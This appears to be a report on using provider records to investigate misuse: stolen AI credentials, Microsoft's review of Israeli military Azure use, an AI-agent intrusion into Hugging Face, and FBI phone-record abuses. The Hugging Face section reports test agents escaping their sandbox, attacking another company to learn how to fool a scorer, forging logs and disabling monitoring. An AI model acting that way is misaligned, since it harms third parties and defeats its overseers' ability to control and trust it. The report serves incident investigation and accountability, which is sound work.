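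Bills are much better at revealing large-scale theft. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), from the security company Sysdig, estimates that intruders who run AI models on stolen credentials could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Their motives ranged from free personal use to selling access to people in sanctioned countries or people the AI services had banned. The bill would alert the victim in any of these cases, but it wouldn't show what the users had asked the models for.

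Smaller thefts are easiest to spot at companies that don't use AI. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, also from a security company, suggests that such companies treat any request to a model as a warning. If employees use models every day, an intruder's requests are much harder to pick out.

Patterns across many requests can reveal more than any single request. If an account sends 50,000 long requests and gets a five-token answer to each, the customer is probably sorting documents into categories. The documents might be intercepted private messages or complaints about late parcels. Other usage data, such as the amount of storage, can help narrow the possibilities, as it did in Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of Azure.

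### Following an intruder through an audit log

The Nova Pro case shows how much individual audit log fields can add to the sequence of events. The identity field contained "webdev", a set of permissions belonging to a web server, and the server's ID number. Another field showed that the server had obtained credentials through an older AWS method that requires no prior authentication. This was consistent with the flaw in the web application, which let an outsider make the server request its own credentials and pass them on.

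The intruder tried and failed to create a user called "adm1n", with a 1 in place of the i. The log also recorded that the intruder used a command-line tool on Windows and later signed in through a web browser without multi-factor authentication.

Another field linked the request for a list of AI models to a browser session. AWS thinks the switch to a different region was almost certainly deliberate, since companies often monitor some regions less closely than others. The "readOnly" field, which helped distinguish requests that only viewed information from those that performed an action, was "true" for the list and "false" for the prompt that followed. The log also recorded the version of Nova Pro and a limit of 1,024 tokens on the answer.

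The customer then said that the web server had no business reason to use AI, a fact that was not in the log. Without that information, investigators might have thought the request came from a new feature of the web application.

None of these fields identified the intruder. The internet address might have belonged to the intruder's home or to another victim's computer, and investigators would probably have to serve a legal demand on an internet company to find out. User names in a log can also mislead. When someone mistypes a user name while signing in, AWS replaces it in the log with "HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS". Some intruders have created users with that name so that investigators would think AWS had concealed the real name.

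Without the text of the response, it is also unclear whether Nova Pro helped the intruder or refused the request. AWS treats the token counts as confirmation that the intruder prompted the model successfully and received a response. At 126 tokens, the response was far below the limit, so the model probably finished it normally, but a refusal could easily be that long.

Other cases may be harder to follow. Red Canary recommends looking for long-lasting access keys, which intruders usually prefer, but that search would have missed this intruder's temporary credentials. It also warns that Microsoft Azure customers can see very little unless they route their AI requests through an additional gateway.

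The table below compares what each type of record can contribute, assuming that the provider kept it.

| Question | Bills | Customer files, contracts and support tickets | Audit log | Chip, power and network readings | Prompts and answers, if logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | The account that paid | The customer's name, if genuine | The account or machine, and its internet address | No | Sometimes, if users identify themselves |
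| When? | To the second or only to the month, depending on how the provider charges | The dates of orders and requests for help | To the second | To the second or better | Usually to the second |
| How much? | An upper limit on operations | What the customer planned to use | Sometimes the tokens in each request | A closer estimate of operations | The full length of each exchange |
| What kind of work? | A guess based on scale | The customer's own description | The service, the action and often the model | Training or answering, with some errors | The exact task |
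| For what purpose? | No | Often, if the customer was truthful | Rarely | No | Often, but not always |

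## Microsoft's 2025 review of Israeli military use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated whether the Israeli military had misused Azure. In May it said it had found no breach of its terms. In September, during a second review based on its own business records, it cut off the military's access to some storage and AI services. Many of the relevant records already existed in May, so the case is a good test of when they help an investigator.

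### Usage figures without a purpose

The early press reports relied partly on leaked records. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* drew on commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. +972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, investigated with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian. The three outlets found that dozens of military units had bought Azure services. Translation made up about half of the ministry's monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the Gaza war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter. By March 2024, the military was using 64 times as much of these services as in the month before the war.

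In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Associated Press (AP) reporters Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) also used internal Microsoft data and put the increase at nearly 200 times. The two teams may have used different baselines or counted different services. The AP team also found that the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13,600 terabytes by July 2024.

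These figures rose steeply during the war, but an army at war has many reasons to translate and store more. +972 Magazine acknowledged that the documents didn't specify how the units used the tools. The best clue was that about a third of the purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, which made intelligence or combat work more likely than office work. Reporters had to rely on interviews to learn more. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages it had gathered through mass surveillance.

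Microsoft (2025) responded in May, after interviewing dozens of employees, assessing documents and hiring an outside firm to help. It reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains what the review missed, because the phone calls at the centre of the next report were allegedly stored on Azure.

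### The allegation about phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the three news organisations published a much more specific claim. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of Palestinian mobile calls a day. Officers could play back the earlier calls of people they later became interested in. The article drew on internal Microsoft files and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Three of the Unit 8200 sources said the system had helped to prepare airstrikes, and several sources said it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

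The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they follow international law. After publication, they added that Microsoft had not been working with them on storing or processing data.

According to the files, Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, and a smaller amount in Ireland. The Guardian described the Dutch total as equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dividing one figure by the other gives the size of an hour of sound:

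11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours = 57.5 megabytes per hour ≈ 128,000 bits per second

This rate fits recorded speech, since an uncompressed recording of telephone quality takes 8,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, which is also 128,000 bits per second. The match is not independent evidence that the data was audio, because the word "equivalent" suggests that somebody converted terabytes into hours using an assumed rate. If so, the division only gives back that rate. The same space could instead hold about 5 million hours of high-definition video.

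A better check uses figures that don't depend on that conversion. Sources said the unit's slogan was "a million calls an hour" and that it typically kept calls for about a month, which would be 720 million calls. If the average call lasted three minutes, they would total 36 million hours and fill about 2,100 terabytes at the rate above. So the military had several times the storage needed for the alleged archive.

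That makes the allegation feasible, but it doesn't show that the archive existed, whose calls were in it or what officers did with them. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that it was impossible to tell how much of the total data belonged to Unit 8200. Sources later put the call archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story in the Irish Examiner.

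### What the second review examined

Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had examined business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's content.

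Smith said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some subscriptions held by a unit within the ministry. Smith didn't name the unit, but sources told the Guardian it was Unit 8200.

CBS News noted that Microsoft didn't elaborate on what the evidence showed, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from bills and how much from messages. This matters because an engineer's email about audio files would reveal much more about the purpose of the storage than an invoice would. The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft engineers understood that the data would contain raw intelligence, including audio. Messages of this kind may have been decisive in the second review, though Microsoft has not said so.

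The two findings Microsoft published still have some value, because they are hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial and come from a company with a commercial reason to keep its customer happy. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This was a sensible way to deal with the missing content, since the ministry could explain uses that the billing records didn't show. The summary doesn't include the ministry's reply.

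But Microsoft's own conduct was also in question, so it was not a neutral record keeper. According to the leaked notes of a 2021 meeting, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Unit 8200's plan to move much of its data to Azure. Microsoft told The Guardian that Nadella joined only for the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. The company chose the law firm, directed the review through its lawyers and decided what to publish.

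### Why the first review found nothing

The two reviews addressed different questions. To find out whether Azure had helped to harm people in Gaza, an investigator would have to trace intelligence from Microsoft's servers to a military decision, which invoices don't record. The August allegation named a unit, a type of data and two countries, so investigators could compare it with storage bills for each region and look for the staff who had worked on the project. They needed these details because managers had told engineers not to mention Unit 8200 by name, and searching only for the name could have missed relevant messages.

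The change of question can't be the whole explanation, because in May Microsoft had also cleared the ministry of breaking its terms, which the company says forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft also had a lead before that first review ended, though a much vaguer one. The intelligence officer's account had been public since February, and AP had reported that internal data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

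The first review may also have relied on employees who withheld information. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that the May finding was understood to rest on assurances from staff in Israel, and that executives later feared some of them had hidden key details. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the second inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. Several people managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they point to a weakness in correspondence as evidence. The employees closest to a customer write much of it, and they can leave out what they don't want headquarters to know.

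Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He said this information had helped the review. Microsoft had held the billing records for years but acted only after outsiders told it what to look for. This suggests that it would otherwise have missed the surveillance, though Smith did not say so.

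Bills therefore seem more useful for checking a specific allegation than for finding misuse in the first place. A stolen account's bill can be obviously wrong for its owner, but a military's bill is expected to rise during a war. The journalists had the same problem in January, when they had detailed usage figures but still couldn't tell what the services were for. Internal messages are a more promising source of first suspicions. If the leaked files are genuine, a determined reviewer could have found signs of the project in Microsoft's own documents before any newspaper did.

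### The transfer of the data

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Neither the IDF nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions.

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, using internal screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the ICCL says the ministry began transferring the data on 7 August, eight days before Microsoft announced its review, and that Microsoft made this possible by raising limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. The ICCL argues that Microsoft hampered its own investigation and put evidence beyond the reach of European authorities. Microsoft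 told RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against Microsoft over Israeli data* that moving the data was the customer's choice and had "in no way impeded" its investigation.

Microsoft's reply is reasonable for its own review, because the company had already decided not to read the content and still had its bills and messages. But the reply doesn't address the point about regulators, who might have had the power to demand the recordings while they were stored in Europe. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice and finance ministries had raised a similar concern, that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data.

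The transfer itself would also have left evidence. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires an average rate of about 106 gigabits per second, which should stand out in a provider's network records. If Microsoft staff did raise the limits, there is probably a dated request and a record of who approved it. Investigators could use these records to test the ICCL's timeline without seeing the recordings.

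The surveillance may have continued elsewhere. ComplexDiscovery reported that Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data before losing access. An Israeli official told AP that Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities.

### Objections and later changes

Rights groups welcomed the September decision but considered it too narrow. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which the organisation and five others asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide*, the groups also wanted the full findings and argued that Microsoft's claim not to have known "does not absolve" it, because the risk had been foreseeable.

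Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests against its work for the military, called the decision a significant win but said Microsoft had disabled only a small part of the services, for one unit. Microsoft wouldn't tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. This is a serious gap because journalists had pointed Microsoft to one project, and to review the other subscriptions, Microsoft would have to start from bills and messages, without a specific allegation.

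In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked the departure to an investigation of the subsidiary's work with the Defense Ministry. In the announcement, Microsoft said he was "stepping down" and listed his achievements, according to The National (2026).

The final summary of the inquiry followed in June and reported that the factual findings had not changed. It did not mention the departures. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, periodic policy reviews and better guidance for staff. It had also created a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The channel is probably the most useful change for future investigations, because it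 could bring in specific allegations like those Microsoft got from the press in 2025. None of the measures would give Microsoft more records of what customers do.

The same problem has come up with another customer, the US immigration agency ICE. When campaigners asked about the agency, Microsoft said it had "no visibility" over the kind of data ICE stores on Azure, according to PC Gamer.

Cutting off a customer can also make other evidence harder to use. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attacks. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings prosecutors were using against him.

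Microsoft promised in August 2025 to publish the review's factual findings, but campaigners do not think the June summary fulfilled that promise. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal and human rights groups again demanded a full report, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority received a complaint about an app that the Israeli army uses to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki* reports an allegation that Microsoft's Dutch data centre helped run the app.

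A future investigation may have to rely on other companies' records. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing Globes, reports that the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft from the end of 2026 and that military computing units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google. Both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

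## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Several companies had to combine their records to explain the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas Microsoft could review its customer's conduct mostly from its own. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The case is therefore a good test of whether investigators can reconstruct what AI systems did, but not of whether they can prove that a person intended harm.

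The agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used to supply them with code packages. They had been looking for ways to cheat on the exercises, and many came to think that Hugging Face's systems held something useful.

### Who held which records

| Holder | Records | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' actions and written reasoning, messages between agents, security alerts | Which agents took part and what reasons they wrote down |
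| An outside code sandbox (a space for running untrusted code), which a customer had set up on the cloud company Modal | Logs of what the agents did there | How the agents prepared and directed the attack |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its data-processing machines and programming interface | What the agents reached and copied |
| A storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Files and stolen credentials that the agents had left in a user's account | That two investigations concerned the same intruder |
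| JFrog, the maker of the exploited software | Technical knowledge of the flaws | Whether the escape could have happened as OpenAI described |

OpenAI ran JFrog's software on its own servers, so the logs of the software's use belonged to OpenAI. JFrog helped reproduce the software's flaws and check the repairs. In its release notes, JFrog credits OpenAI with reporting eight flaws, according to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* by the software developer Willison (2026).

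Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had taken over an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Hugging Face had to correct its account to make clear that Modal itself had not been hacked. Modal's records on that customer would therefore have led investigators to another victim, just as Microsoft's account names led to the customers whose keys were stolen.

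### How Hugging Face matched the logs

While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it then worked out which commands had been run and matched them with its own logs from the machines and interface the agents had attacked.

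Each set of logs supplied information missing from the other. A sandbox log can show that an agent sent a request, but not always what the request did at the other end. That may appear in the victim's log, which can show that a server received a request and released a file, though not what the sender was planning. Investigators who match the two logs by time and content can follow an action from the command to its effect.

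Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions in this way and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 | 17,613 |

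The total is probably too low, since Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox logs and the agents also used other routes. Most of the recorded actions failed, but they are still useful evidence of what the agents were trying to reach. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline noted that whenever the agents tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they ran it as a simulation, a precaution that a damage report would not have shown.

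The sandbox logs also changed the apparent length of the attack. The reconstructed campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its wording on this. Investigators use the dates to decide which logs to search, so a two-day error could make them miss the preparation for an attack.

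There were too many events for people to read quickly, so Hugging Face used AI to analyse them. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the commercial models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. The model deciphered most of what the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours instead of days.

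### Two investigations of one event

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company already had more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was behind it. It thought the attacker might have defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open model that had none.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to the hacking exercises and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face.

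On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

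The credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because the agents had found some of them in public places, where someone else could have found them too. The shared account and the server name made a coincidence much less likely.

The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway. But the name alone didn't prove that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, because an outsider could have hijacked an OpenAI server, as the agents had hijacked the sandbox. Only OpenAI had the records to confirm that they were.

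OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents that were using the package software to exchange messages and probe the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. As with Microsoft's billing records, the company had the evidence but didn't recognise what had happened.

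The two companies made the connection by comparing a few distinctive strings, without first pooling their logs. The stolen credentials happened to serve the same purpose as the content that Chocron and colleagues propose planting for agents to read. Companies could routinely make such comparisons after an attack. They could exchange hashes of the credentials, which would reveal a match without disclosing working passwords or customer data.

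### What the later accounts added

By 26 August, Hugging Face and OpenAI had each published a technical report. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published a third. That report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents behaved and why.

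The three reports agree on the main events. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. An internal OpenAI prototype carried out most of the intrusion, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The agents were trying to do well on the exercises.

Some of this agreement rests on separate evidence. Hugging Face's count of actions peaked on 11 July, as did the number of messages that Wijk and colleagues found on a message board the agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems. However, the reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, and Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies for some technical details.

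Hugging Face's July timeline referred to "the agent", as though it had faced a single attacker. Wijk and colleagues later found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents shared credentials and discoveries and gave each other tasks, so they could easily have looked like one intruder from the outside.

The likely motive also changed. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the exercises. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which the agents believed would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an investigator who knew the real rules of the test would have had no reason to suspect this motive.

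OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as searching for models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. Hundreds of agents could easily have had both aims. But Wijk and colleagues had read the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than a list of commands. Hugging Face seems to have misjudged the agents' aims even though it had far more detail than any bill or ordinary audit log provides.

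### What METR and Redwood could see

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided a much larger one. In all, they examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

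The researchers tested how complete this evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that it covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and none recorded the time of each action, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

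Their independence had limits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their remit also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

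The researchers needed that access because the transcripts were far too long to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. At one point it missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out.

In 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had also falsified the log of what happened. In one test, the log showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". The examples the researchers found were all small and obvious, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to spot, even in a tamper-evident log.

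Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe it only in outline. OpenAI also withheld details of how it had trained the prototype, and let Wijk's team quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. The team couldn't explain why many of the agents, including those leading the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

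Hugging Face wanted the public to have the agents' records. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* suggests that researchers could study them safely once OpenAI had removed passwords and details of exploitable flaws. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them when eWeek reported the request, shortly before the August reports.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had also subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents involving the company and its models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other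 developers.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges in the complaint that the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

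Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If that is correct, OpenAI has records of more than 50 incidents that outsiders know little or nothing about.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes at the company, make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

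OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, a spokesman told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so. The state's claims about the subpoenas remain allegations.

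If they are true, three invited researchers saw far more of OpenAI's records than a state government with legal powers did. The difference makes some sense, because the researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, while Bonta was looking for violations of the law. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they made some editorial decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators. A company's voluntary cooperation may therefore be least reliable on questions whose answers could harm it most.

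### Would this work against a deliberate misuser?

The reconstruction succeeded because the important logs survived, the companies helped each other, and OpenAI came forward.

The victim's logs would probably survive a deliberate attack too, if the victim kept them outside the intruder's reach. Getting the attacker's own logs takes luck. Hugging Face got the sandbox logs because the agents had left them where it could retrieve them. A careful criminal would try to delete such logs, but *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who carelessly left complete records of AI sessions, including prompts, on a hijacked server. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that these records covered attacks on at least 14 companies.

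OpenAI had transcripts because it was running an experiment and wanted to study the results. Someone misusing AI would have no such reason to keep logs, and a commercial AI developer might already have deleted any prompts it held. AI systems may also interfere with the records. Boone notes that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

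The victims should still cooperate fairly well, because Hugging Face, Modal and the owner of a hijacked account would all have reasons to help catch a criminal. Foreign companies might respond slowly, and the misuser's own suppliers might demand a subpoena or warrant before helping.

Someone who misuses AI deliberately is very unlikely to come forward. OpenAI had strong reasons to do so, because Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server and many employees knew about the tests. A criminal would use stolen accounts, and a government could deny involvement and classify its logs. Investigators might still identify the culprit from payments, internet addresses or an informer. Without such a lead, the victim would be in the same position as Hugging Face on 16 July, when it had more than 17,000 recorded events but no suspect.

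## What telephone company records revealed about surveillance abuses

Governments and intruders have abused access to telephone companies' records or to the telephone network several times since 2001. The companies' records helped expose the abuse in some cases, but in others outsiders didn't see the records for years, or the company helped keep its role secret.

### Why telephone companies keep records

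Telephone companies made call records for billing, but a long-standing US Federal Communications Commission rule required those that billed for long-distance ("toll") calls to keep the records for 18 months, even after the customer had paid. The records had to include the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call.

Toll records describe what customers did but not which officials looked at the records or why, so they are little help in catching an official who looked without permission. For that, an investigator needs the carrier's file of government demands or its wiretap records. Under rules that followed a 1994 wiretapping law, US carriers have to document every interception, including unauthorised ones. They record the number tapped, the start time, the officer who presented the legal authority, the person who signed it and the employee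 in charge. An auditor can compare these records with the court orders and look for taps without one.

### The FBI's promised subpoenas

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI wanted telephone records faster than its normal procedure allowed. The Constitution has given dialled numbers little protection since *Smith v. Maryland*, so the main limits came from the 1986 law that also covers cloud customers' account records. That law let the FBI demand toll records with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. But a senior official had to certify in writing that the records were relevant to an authorised terrorism or espionage investigation, and FBI policy required four levels of approval.

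The FBI's shortcut to telephone records began in New York, where an analyst from one telephone company worked in the FBI's office with direct access to the company's records. By late 2004, employees of three companies were working in a unit at FBI headquarters. According to a 2010 report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the employees had FBI email accounts and attended the unit's meetings, and one of them kept an email folder called "TEAM USA".

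Agents gave these employees "exigent letters", which cited urgent circumstances to request records. Most of the letters said that the FBI had already sent subpoena requests to a federal prosecutor, who would serve the subpoenas as soon as possible. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010), Fine told Congress that in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena, and that many of the letters did not involve an emergency.

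The inspectors identified 722 letters that the headquarters unit issued between March 2003 and November 2006, and 76 from other FBI staff. The 722 letters covered more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Only 77 of those letters specified a range of dates, so the FBI often received records covering much longer periods than it needed.

Agents also obtained information on at least 3,500 numbers without even an exigent letter. They asked by email, by telephone, in person or on sticky notes. Sometimes a company employee gave them a "sneak peek" by describing the records or letting them look at the screen. One senior counterterrorism official told the inspectors it was "like having the ATM in your living room".

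The companies had good evidence of what was happening. One employee kept a log of the requests. Another kept a spreadsheet of requests for which the FBI still owed a subpoena or national security letter, sent agents reminders, and raised the problem with two successive heads of the unit. But the people he complained to were responsible for the practice. An analyst told the inspectors that "it wasn't my place to police the police". Some company employees made the practice easier by writing the exigent letters themselves for agents to sign, and one set up a desktop shortcut to produce them.

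FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and didn't stop them. The letters became public only because Congress, when it renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, told the Inspector General to review the FBI's use of national security letters, a slightly different kind of request, including any illegal use. According to a news story reposted by the National Whistleblower Center (2007), Congress added this requirement over the Bush administration's objections.

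For the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), inspectors interviewed more than 100 FBI employees, visited four field offices, examined 77 case files and 293 national security letters, and tested the FBI's database of these letters for errors. In doing so, they found the exigent letters, which agents had been using to avoid the national security letter process that Congress wanted to know about.

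The inspectors then checked whether the promised paperwork had ever followed. They chose 88 exigent letters at random and asked the FBI for the matching documents. For the first 25, the FBI could produce only 14 national security letters, all unsigned copies. One was dated 481 days after the exigent letter it was supposed to cover. The results were so poor that the inspectors didn't ask the FBI to finish the sample.

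For the 2010 report, the inspectors used subpoenas to get copies of the letters and related documents from the three companies, and interviewed 31 of the 32 people who had signed letters. The companies' files were especially important because the FBI had not required the unit's staff to keep copies. Even so, the count is probably too low. One New York agent estimated that he had signed at least 50 or 60 letters, but the inspectors found 19.

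After the inspectors started asking questions in 2006, FBI officials issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records they already had, although the law doesn't allow the FBI to authorise such requests retroactively. The inspectors also found that agents investigating a leak had used an exigent letter to get reporters' telephone records, which stayed in an FBI database for more than three years. The FBI later deleted the records for nearly 20% of the numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters. Federal prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

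Company records were essential for measuring this abuse, but they had existed for more than three years without leading to an outside inquiry. The letters contained a false promise, and anyone with both the letters and the prosecutors' files could have discovered that it was false by comparing them. Nobody outside the arrangement had a reason to do so until Congress gave the inspectors one.

### Incorrect records at the National Security Agency

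The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from communications, used to collect Americans' call records in bulk. Congress changed this in 2015, after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the agency's surveillance. According to PBS, the new law left the records with the telephone companies and let the agency query them.

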